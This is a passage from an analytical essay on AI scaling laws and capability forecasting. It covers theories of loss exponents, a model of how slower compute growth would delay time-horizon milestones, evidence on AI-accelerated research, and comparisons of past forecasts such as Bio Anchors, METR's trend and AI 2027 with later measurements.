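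The language-statistics theory could reconcile these results with a strong role for data. Its formula holds only for models that quickly learn to use everything within distance n\*. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks not to meet this condition. They didn't test LSTMs, but a one-layer LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a fixed amount of memory, so it might not meet the condition either. Data would then set the exponent for architectures that meet the condition, and the others would have smaller exponents. This would also explain why Gundlach and colleagues found almost the same exponent for early and modern Transformers.

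This means that the move to Transformers may have been a one-time gain. But Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether a better class of architectures exists, because convolutional networks did better on one artificial language than the paper's formula allows.

In the dimension-based theory, d is the dimension of the data as the trained network represents them, so it can differ between architectures. With κ = 2/d, the two exponents would correspond to about 30 dimensions for the LSTM and 22 for the Transformer. Nobody has checked this for these models, and if researchers can measure d only after training, the theory is little help in predicting a change in the exponent.

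The difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents could also be temporary. Liu and Gore suggest that exponents depend on the data early in training, while predictions are still vague, and settle at 1/3 later. They use this to explain why theories based on language statistics give lower exponents than Chinchilla's. The models in the LSTM comparison had losses of about 4 nats or more, so they may never have left the early phase. If both architectures later reached the same exponent, the Transformer's advantage would stop growing.

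Depth may also help explain the LSTMs' lower exponent. The Transformers became deeper as they grew, while every LSTM in the comparison had one layer. If keeping depth fixed adds loss that a larger model can't remove, the LSTMs were approaching a higher floor than the 1.9 nats that Gundlach and colleagues subtracted, which would lower their measured exponent. But two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer ones, so depth is less likely to be the main reason.

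Architecture class seems the most plausible explanation, because it accounts for both the large difference in slope between LSTMs and Transformers and the small differences among Transformers. Training LSTMs to much lower losses would help test this. The difference between LSTMs and Transformers should persist if architecture is responsible and disappear if it belongs to an early phase.

### Prediction or explanation after the fact?

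The theories differ in which changes should move the exponents and in what they can predict before anyone has seen the loss curve:

| Theory | Should change the exponents | Should leave them alone | Known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data dimension (Bahri and colleagues) | New kinds of data, noisier inputs | Broader answer categories | α and β, if researchers choose the dimension |
| Discrete skills (Michaud and colleagues) | Text that uses skills in different proportions | Storing each skill in fewer parameters | β, once α is known |
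| Language statistics (Cagnetta and colleagues) | Text with different long-range links | Switching between suitable deep architectures | β for a given corpus |
| Fixed mechanisms (Liu and Gore) | Replacing softmax | New data or optimizers | α, β and κ |

Of these, only the language-statistics theory has predicted an exponent for a particular natural text and then passed a test on newly trained models. The fixed-mechanism theory gives more numbers, but it appeared in 2026, two years after the refit, and was tested on existing models. Both 0.28 and 0.37 are counted as close to 1/3 in that work. A forecaster needs a narrower standard of agreement, because after a thousandfold increase in data, the remaining penalty is almost twice as large with an exponent of 0.28 as with 0.37.

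A theory can also be useful by suggesting a better method. Ferbach and colleagues reasoned that the value of each further token of context declines as a power law, so useful information is spread over ever longer stretches of text. An optimizer with a fixed memory should then fall behind as training goes on, so they gave ADANA a memory that lengthens. They still had to find the size of the gain and the right setting by experiment.

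### What the theories imply for joint changes

In the skills theory, a model can learn only as many skills as its parameters or its data allow, whichever number is smaller. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that this is too simple, because larger models also learn more from each token.

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) reaches a similar result for simple linear models, in which one resource is always the bottleneck. The exponent for that resource depends on the data and the model. Adding a resource that isn't the bottleneck brings the loss towards a fixed limit, and the gap to that limit shrinks with an exponent of 1. An exponent measured while one resource is the bottleneck therefore can't be used to forecast the effect of adding that resource once another becomes the bottleneck.

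The formula with separate terms for time, width and depth covers joint changes more directly. At the best split, training time accounts for half of the reducible loss, width for a third and depth for a sixth. If developers stopped widening their models at that point, a third of the reducible loss would remain no matter how much depth and training they added. Liu and colleagues note that models between 70 and 700 billion parameters have grown mainly in depth, so this limit could matter in practice.

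Liu and Gore also argue that developers may run short of training steps before text, because repeating a varied corpus still adds steps. The experiments on repeated text suggest that repetition works for a few epochs, after which its value falls.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) instead fits one formula to parameters, data, training steps, inference compute and several training settings. On the paper's collection of tasks, this formula extrapolated considerably more accurately than others. It can help when developers change the mix of inputs it covers, but because it doesn't describe a mechanism, it gives no reason to expect the same constants after they adopt a new architecture.

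## What happens to the forecast if compute growth slows?

A forecast for a compute slowdown depends on how fast researchers find better methods, which the theories of scaling don't cover. In the earlier example, where compute growth drops from 4.1× to 2× a year, progress continues at 49% of its old pace if efficiency growth slows in proportion and at 71% if it doesn't slow at all. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker argued for a proportional slowdown in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025). In their model, developers find better methods by running experiments, which also need compute.

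### Why time horizons would grow in proportion to compute

The model has two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of current methods, and E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. The second equation comes from the economics of growth, where Charles Jones used it in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas. λ measures how much more progress comes from more experiments, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as methods improve. (This β is not the Chinchilla data exponent.)

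Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, so λ·g_E = β·g_A, and

g_A = (λ/β)·g_E

If experimental compute stopped growing, methods would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. As before, the time horizon grows at η(g_C + g_A), where η is its elasticity with respect to training compute. If developers keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same way, both grow at one rate, g, and

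g_Y = η(1 + λ/β)·g

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon.

Efficiency growth takes time to adjust. When it is near its steady rate, the remaining gap closes at a rate of about λ·g_E. If λ is 1, half of the gap closes in about six months when compute grows 4.1× a year, and in a year when it grows 2×. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker ignore this lag, so their forecast is slightly too pessimistic early in a slowdown.

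### What the Llama and Qwen models can test

The argument starts from two observations: time horizons grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, and so did the compute that developers spent on research. Rearranging the last equation gives

η = g_Y / ((1 + λ/β)·g)

Everything on the right is constant, so η is too, which makes F a power law. But this conclusion depends on both the trends and the assumed model, so the trends can't be used to test it. If methods improved at a steady pace regardless of compute, the same two trends would still imply a constant η, but the forecast for a slowdown would be different.

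Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested the constant elasticity separately on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because the models within each family share their methods and differ in compute. This gave them 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. They inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores and ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark, but a single slope for all of them.

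The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within these groups, or 94.9% after the earlier adjustment for how models split their compute. The adjusted slope was about 0.454, so a tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much compute.

The trend appears to flatten among the largest models. A curve that allows for this, with a slope that falls as compute grows, explained 97.2% of the variation, including nearly half of what the straight line had left unexplained. If the flattening is real, η isn't constant, and the model can't reproduce two perfectly steady trends. Two families are too few to tell whether it is real.

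The main question is whether efficiency growth falls when developers have less compute for experiments. Even a perfect straight line couldn't answer it, because methods are constant within a family. The authors acknowledge that their results don't distinguish their model from others with a constant elasticity. The data therefore support a power law for F much better than they support a proportional slowdown.

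### Why distant milestones slip furthest

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information, for their forecast. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that compute after 2030 would grow as fast as between 2029 and 2030. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that.

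The model then predicts that AI will complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the predicted delay is seven years. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI spends on them.

The delays differ because of how much of the distance remains when the slowdown begins. Suppose a milestone lies n years beyond that point on the old trend, and the pace falls to a fraction f of its former value. The milestone now takes n/f years, so the delay is

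n·(1/f − 1)

If progress slows to a quarter of its previous pace, a milestone forecast for one year after the slowdown begins slips by three years, and one forecast for two years after slips by six. A model's horizon at 80% reliability is always shorter than its horizon at 50%, so it has more growth left to reach the same task length at the slower pace, and that milestone slips further.

If the elasticity fell as compute grew, the delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50% reliability would be seven years instead of two. If returns increased with compute, the main forecast would overstate the delays. The slowdown scenario is mainly an illustration, and it extends one company's plans well beyond the years they covered.

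### How fast have methods been improving?

The model is also the source of the earlier figure of about 3.5× a year for algorithmic progress. Solving for the growth of efficiency gives

g_A = g_Y/η − g_C

A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows at a continuous rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing by the fitted exponent of 0.454 gives a growth rate of 2.62 for effective compute. Physical compute that grows 4.1× a year accounts for 1.41 of this, which leaves 1.21 for algorithmic progress, or about 3.4× a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used growth rates from the models in METR's data and got 1.265, with a 95% interval of 0.667 to 3.614, or 1.9× to 37× a year.

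The result is sensitive to the elasticity. The same arithmetic gives 7.3× a year with an elasticity of 0.35 but only 1.8× with one of 0.6. If compute growth slowed from 4.1× to 2× while methods kept improving at their old rate, the pace of progress would be 65% of its earlier level at one end of the published interval and 86% at the other.

### Adding researchers to the model

The main model leaves out researchers, on the assumption that experimental compute is the bottleneck. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without more hardware. Becker (2025), in *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, called proportional growth a reasonable business-as-usual model only as long as AI systems still cannot do this.

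In an appendix, the authors replace E with a mixture of experimental compute and research labour, L:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·(E^(1−s)·L^s)^λ

where s is labour's share. The steady growth rate of efficiency becomes

g_A = (λ/β)·[(1 − s)·g_E + s·g_L]

Anson Ho and Whitfill estimate s ≈ 0.67 and λ/β ≈ 0.95 for OpenAI, and Epoch AI's figure for staff growth is 1.6× a year. With these values, halving compute growth cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%, slightly less than the 50% in the main model. If hiring slowed along with compute, because the same investors pay for both, the reduction would return to 50%.

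Even if labour makes up two thirds of the research input, it hardly changes the result, because headcount has grown only 1.6× a year. That is 0.47 in natural logarithms, compared with 1.41 for compute, and training compute also raises the time horizon directly. But the result applies only while research labour grows about as fast as headcount, and AI systems that do research could make it grow much faster.

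The table applies these constants to the slowdown in compute growth from 4.1× to 2× a year. The constants imply that efficiency was growing 2.1× a year before the slowdown. If it kept growing at that rate, progress would continue at 67% of its former rate, slightly below the earlier figure of 71%.

| What drives efficiency growth | Efficiency growth after the slowdown | Pace of progress | Yearly growth in research labour that would restore the old pace |
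|---|---|---|---|
| A trend of its own | 2.1× | 67% | none would |
| Experimental compute and labour | 1.7× | 56% | 7× |
| Half from larger training runs, half from experiments and labour | 1.6× | 53% | 39× |
| Experimental compute alone | 1.4× | 49% | none would |

The two middle rows predict paces only three points apart, but they differ greatly on whether AI researchers could make up for scarce compute. Both assume that enough labour can always replace missing experiments. In practice, a thousand researchers sharing one small cluster may spend most of their time waiting for results.

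### AI systems as research labour

The best recent evidence on AI research labour is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, compute figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research.

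If progress were always proportional to compute growth, the pace of progress couldn't have nearly doubled without a similar rise in compute growth. The result therefore counts against the strict form of the model, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic's compute was still growing quickly, so we can't infer from it what would have happened if compute growth had slowed.

The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fall to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

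Employees' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the most capable internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier. Such estimates can be badly wrong. Becker describes an experiment in which experienced programmers expected AI to speed up their tasks, but it slowed them down.

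In the labour version of the model, the acceleration could also come from a jump in research labour. With λ at 1 and compute growing 4.1× a year, a sudden sevenfold rise in labour would at first make progress about 1.9 times as fast. If labour then went back to growing 1.6× a year, progress a year later would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before the jump, because researchers would have used up the easier improvements. One fast year could therefore be a temporary burst or part of a lasting change, depending on whether AI keeps adding research labour at the same rate.

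Two measurements at OpenAI suggest that AI is still mostly an assistant. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes an analysis of the code for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Contributors merged work that would have taken very high effort on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, pointed to OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, where its models succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a human less than 15 minutes. Their horizon at 80% reliability was about 15 minutes, while an Anthropic model had reached three hours at the same reliability on METR's coding tasks. The two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that benchmark horizons overstate how much research AI can do alone.

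### Could progress continue with compute held fixed?

The dispute over a software-only singularity is a dispute about the extreme case of a slowdown, in which compute stops growing altogether. Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount of AI labour grows in proportion to the efficiency of current methods. With E constant and L proportional to A, the research equation becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β + sλ)

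The growth rate of A rises over time if s·(λ/β) > 1. With Ho and Whitfill's constants, the product is 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.64. Because this is below 1, each round of improvement would lead to a smaller one, and progress would slow.

Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives reasons to correct such estimates in both directions. Most of the estimates assume efficiency has grown 3× a year, but Ho's review for Epoch AI put the figure closer to 10×. The ratio λ/β is efficiency growth divided by the growth of research inputs, so using 10× multiplies it by ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1. The product rises from 0.64 to 1.33, so progress would speed up.

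Ho's correction in the other direction concerns training compute. Existing models of the research process include research effort, and sometimes experimental compute, as sources of better methods, but to Ho's knowledge none includes the growth of training runs. If scale-dependent improvements such as the Transformer produced much of the measured efficiency growth, these models overstate research's contribution, because some of the gains came from larger runs. In the calculation above, the product falls back below 1 if more than a quarter of past efficiency growth came from larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues' 88% share is far above that, but it excludes better data and comes from very small models.

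Researchers may also need large runs to recognise a good idea. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and described many innovations that looked good at small scale but not at large. Reasoning training would probably have done little for a model the size of GPT-2.

Progress could continue through methods that don't need larger training runs. AI systems doing research might find many scale-independent improvements, or a few that are far better than anything humans have found. Developers might also improve their data, perhaps by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning, without making their models larger. Ho suspects that large improvements of this kind are hard to find, because human researchers would otherwise have found more of them already. He now considers a software-only explosion less likely than he once did, but still puts about a 15% chance on five orders of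 magnitude of software progress in a single year.

Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Phil Trammell wrote in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of AI researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and recombining the results. By contrast, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR foresaw no significant bottlenecks for the following 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that judgement. The company it studied had growing compute, and none of the other evidence comes from a developer with a fixed supply of chips either.

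### The year when training compute hardly grew

Ho observed that capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute hardly grew, which seems to contradict the proportional model. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model.

The model distinguishes training from experiments, so it doesn't predict that progress would have stopped. If training compute stayed level and experimental compute kept its old growth rate, the pace would be

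(λ/β) / (1 + λ/β) = 0.95/1.95

or about half of its former value. Experimental compute probably did keep growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. In one version of their forecast, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that training runs use only about a tenth of a developer's research compute, so there was plenty of room for more experiments.

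But the pace of improvement rose instead of falling by half. Epoch AI found that the top score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Scores have kept improving since. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index, 12 points above Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released ten months earlier.

Reasoning models are the most likely explanation for the faster pace. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four capability measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer at about the same time, so the data can't separate these causes. The forecasting model doesn't include compute per answer, and Ho favours better data as an explanation.

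Ho's premise is also uncertain, because public information about the training compute of closed models has been scarce since early 2025. The observation is good evidence that progress can continue while training runs stop growing for a year, but weak evidence about a general slowdown, in which compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and answering users would become scarcer at the same time.

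### Is compute growth slowing?

Epoch AI reports that frontier training compute grows 5× a year. OpenAI's total compute grew about 4× in both 2024 and 2025, and forecasts of its data-centre capacity suggested similar growth in 2026. A general slowdown therefore hadn't begun at the leading developers, but several sources of growth have limits.

Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer, by 1.4× a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile and that developers will reach this limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth of 5× a year would fall to about 3.6× unless developers used more chips at once.

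The supply of chips is another limit on compute growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, growing more slowly than OpenAI's. OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than the total because they used only 15% to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of that year. If two companies with a 20% share quadruple their compute annually while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can't keep growing much faster than the world's.

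Faster growth in total compute would be expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Sustaining growth of 4× a year would require spending to more than double annually, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Becker also expects money to become a more important limit than power or other physical constraints.

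If the leading developers' compute growth fell from 4× to 3× a year, progress would run at 79% of its former pace under the proportional model, 82% with the labour constants, and 86% if methods kept improving as before. The estimates differ much more if spending stops growing. Yearly purchases of compute would then grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which has been improving 1.49× a year, and growth in the total stock would gradually slow to the same rate. At that rate, the three estimates would be 29%, 39% and 53%.

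## How have extrapolations fared against later observations?

We can now compare several older extrapolations with what followed, although we can't check forecasts of a compute slowdown until it happens. A forecaster can get the date right with the wrong constants, so the comparison needs to check both.

### Four possible errors

Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone when the reducible loss falls from its present value R₀ to a threshold R\*. With compute growing at g_C and efficiency at g_A, the wait in years is

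T = ln(R₀/R\*) / (κ(g_C + g_A))

The forecaster can be wrong about the growth of inputs (g_C), the efficiency rate (g_A), the exponent (κ) or the threshold (R\*). A forecaster who uses a benchmark or task length instead of loss can also pick a metric that doesn't track the ability in question, which amounts to a mistake about the threshold.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose compute grows 4.1× a year, the true κ is 0.178 and efficiency grows 2.1× a year. A forecaster who assumes that κ is 0.154 and efficiency grows 3× a year will still correctly predict that the reducible loss halves in 1.8 years. But if methods then stopped improving, the next halving would take 2.8 years, while the forecaster, using 0.154, would expect 3.2.

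### GPT-4's final loss

OpenAI avoided most of these errors when it predicted GPT-4's loss. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to smaller models trained with the same methodology and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the full run started, OpenAI used this fit to predict, very accurately, GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data.

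The exponent had to be nearly right for this to work. Ferbach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.120 to points from OpenAI's chart. At that value, ten thousand times the compute cuts the reducible loss to a third. An exponent of 0.110 would have left the reducible loss about 10% higher.

This was still an easier test than a forecast several years ahead. OpenAI chose the compute budget, kept the recipe fixed and measured the same loss on the same text, so only the exponent, coefficient and floor of the fitted curve could be wrong. The result is good evidence that a fixed-recipe exponent can hold over four orders of magnitude of compute, but it doesn't show how fast methods improve.

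OpenAI had more trouble predicting abilities. It predicted how well GPT-4 would do on most groups of problems in HumanEval, a programming test, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) covered decades and had to forecast every input. Cotra used biological comparisons, such as the computing power of the human brain, to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, then projected when developers would have that much effective compute. The median date was about 2053.

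Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumptions with a later review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and projections from companies' plans. Cotra came close on spending and the price of compute, but didn't account for training runs getting longer. The large error was in algorithmic progress, where Cotra assumed that efficiency would grow about 1.3× a year, halving the compute needed for a given result every 32 months. Crox's figure was 3× a year, a halving time of just under 8 months. With physical compute growing 3.6× a year, effective compute grew 10.7× a year.

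Cotra had started from a study by Hernandez and Brown of image classifiers. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. Cotra then lengthened the halving time, on the grounds that researchers can improve narrow benchmarks more easily than transformative abilities. The effect compounds over five years:

| Halving time | Efficiency gain after five years | Growth in effective compute, if physical compute grows 3.6× a year |
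|---|---|---|
| 32 months (Cotra's assumption) | 3.7× | 2,200× |
| 16 months (matching AlexNet) | 13× | 8,100× |
| 8 months | 181× | 110,000× |

Assuming a halving time of 32 months instead of 8 makes about a 49-fold difference, equivalent to three years of growth in physical compute. Using the AlexNet study's 16 months instead of 8 accounts for a factor of 13, and lengthening 16 months to 32 accounts for the remaining factor of 3.7. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress had received the least attention of any part of the model.

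Astral Codex Ten attributes the gap to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so researchers had already found most of the simple efficiency gains, while frontier models still had plenty of room to improve. A related explanation is scale dependence. The compute needed to match a fixed result keeps shrinking, so studies that track it miss methods that help mainly in large training runs. Gundlach's estimate of progress at a constant 10^18 FLOP implies that efficiency doubles about every 18 months, close to the AlexNet figure. If scale dependence explains the gap, the forecast's apparent error in the efficiency rate was actually an error about slopes.

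The threshold remains untested, because nobody knows how much compute a transformative system needs. Astral Codex Ten considers the biological comparisons a good match for how far AI seems to have come, but this is a subjective judgement.

### Two forecasts from 2023

Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Davidson's rate of algorithmic progress was also far too low. The feedback had barely taken effect by 2025, so it can't explain why effective compute had grown so much faster than the model assumed. A stronger feedback loop could have produced an earlier and perhaps more accurate date without correcting the rate of algorithmic progress.

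Epoch AI reached a median of 2029 the same year by extrapolating the Chinchilla formula directly. Its forecast depends on how many tokens a human judge would need to tell an AI's scientific writing from an expert's. The middle of Epoch's range is about 21,000 tokens. Epoch assumes that people need about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge, who would therefore need about 400 tokens. Reducible loss measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge. To remain undetected for 400 tokens, a model would need a reducible loss of roughly 0.01 nats, compared with about 0.25 for Chinchilla.

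Over such a long extrapolation, the result depends heavily on the exponent. Reaching 0.01 nats takes about 5 × 10^32 FLOP with the published Chinchilla constants but only 3 × 10^30 with the refitted ones. The difference is nearly 200-fold, or just over two years of growth in effective compute at 10.7× a year. Epoch AI allowed for errors in the exponents and treated the result as an upper bound, which it then adjusted downwards by judgement. It also listed the constant A as 306, although Hoffmann and colleagues published 406. Using 306 would lower the requirement by a factor of about 2.3, partly offsetting the effect of the low published exponent.

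The efficiency rate, like Cotra's, came from image recognition, but from a different study, which found a halving time of about nine months. Using evidence from images therefore doesn't fully explain Cotra's mistake. Even if transformative AI arrives in 2029, the date won't show whether the exponent, the 53-fold adjustment for human judges or the correction to the upper bound was right.

Errors in forecasting compute growth have mattered less over short periods. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* projected that training compute would grow about 3.5× a year, more slowly than before. If it instead kept growing 5× a year, actual compute after 18 months was only 1.7 times the forecast.

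### METR's time-horizon trend

METR's trend uses only calendar time, so later measurements can test its pace but not how much compute and methods contributed to it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR put the 50% horizon of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, at about 110 minutes. The paper also reported the seven-month doubling time, but noted that growth might have been faster since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the faster doubling time at four months.

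By early 2026, the faster pace looked more accurate. METR revised its task suite in January, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* estimates from the revised data that time horizons were growing about 10× a year, compared with 3× before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer expand so cheaply.

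*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, or 10× a year. The predicted slowdown therefore had not appeared.

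The table starts from o3's 110 minutes and extends three possible trends to September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra:

| Assumed trend from April 2025 | Predicted 50% horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 10 hours |
| Doubles every 4 months | 35 hours |
| Doubles in 4 months at first, then each doubling takes 10% less time | 70 hours |
| Measured | about 40 hours |

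The long-run trend underpredicted by a factor of about four after 17 months, while the four-month trend was nearly right. But METR changed the tasks twice in between, and its measurements of long horizons are imprecise. In February 2026 it measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR (2026) acknowledged that even its revised suite had relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration that spring could be a statistical artefact. The November suite has longer tasks, which makes the faster trend more credible.

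Cotra's forecasts show how hard it was to judge the pace of progress from one new model. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after the Opus 4.6 measurement, Cotra called that forecast too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure of about a working week was above the January median but well below the March guess. The year wasn't over, and METR may not have measured the newest models, but the second forecast may have overcorrected for a noisy result.

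None of this shows whether the compute exponent changed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker fitted an elasticity of 0.454. At that value, a doubling time of 3.6 months would require effective compute to grow about 160× a year. With training compute growing 5× a year, algorithms would have to improve 32× a year. A higher elasticity or more reinforcement learning on tasks resembling METR's could produce the same trend with slower algorithmic progress.

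### Fitting a curve that flattens

The trend must stop eventually. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data and predicted that progress would soon flatten. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* compares this prediction with the next model released and ranks it first in a list of wrong predictions that a trend would level off.

Later models didn't flatten the trend either. The leading horizon was about 6 hours in December 2025 and 12 hours in February 2026. After METR tested Claude Mythos that spring, Marcus gave a figure of up to 16 hours in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. By November, the leading horizon was about a working week.

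The problem with such fits is that early data say very little about where an S-shaped curve will level off. If h is the horizon and H its eventual ceiling, the usual formula is

h(t) = H / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. While h is small, the formula is close to H·e^(r(t − t₀)), an ordinary exponential. Even at a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve is only 10% below that exponential. With a horizon of 6 hours, the effect of a 60-hour ceiling would therefore have been far too small to detect in measurements this imprecise. Raising H and moving t₀ later leaves the early part of the curve unchanged, so many ceilings fit equally well.

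The later measurements count against only that particular prediction of flattening. Astral Codex Ten suggests that without a good model of the cause, we should expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. It dates the trend from 2019 and puts the chance of a change within two years at 22%. The result is sensitive to the starting date, and if we count from the acceleration in 2024, about two years before the estimate, the chance is about 50%.

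*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argued in 2025 against drawing strong conclusions from METR's task-length trend, but its author added in 2026 that this argument appeared to have been wrong.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The forecasters who worked on its timeline considered 2027 roughly the most likely year for AI to first outperform the best human programmers, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2033. The medians were later than the most likely year because the forecasts had a long tail of late dates.

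The scenario's time-horizon curve was steeper than an exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Such a curve can reach infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the curve reaches infinity after 4/0.1, or 40, months. If each takes only 5% less time, it does so after 80 months. The data barely determine this percentage, so a small change in it moves the forecast by more than three years.

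One reason to expect some acceleration in the measured horizon has more to do with the metric than with the models. Cotra notes that people can usually divide a month of software work into shorter pieces, but not a one-hour task. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on much longer projects without a comparable rise in ability. So far, the measured horizon is closer to doubling steadily every four months than to following the accelerating curve in the table, although the measurements are too imprecise to rule out mild acceleration.

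In late 2025 the group replaced its earlier approach with the AI Futures Model, based on effective compute. One of its forecasters used a median doubling time of 5.5 months and estimated that AI was speeding up research by a factor of only 1.1. The group's forecasts had moved later by then, but moved earlier again in November 2026, after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, as expecting an intelligence explosion in "2027 after all". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 but, unlike the AI Futures Project, puts the chance below 50%.

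If the 2027 date proves right, it may be because two errors cancelled out. The scenario's curve put the time horizon at months of work by late 2026, much longer than the measured horizon of a working week. But Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. AI may have begun to speed up research at a shorter time horizon than the scenario assumed. If so, the scenario's error about that threshold would offset its error about how fast the horizon grows. This comparison depends on METR's uncertain estimate for a single company.

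### Task lengths inside AI companies

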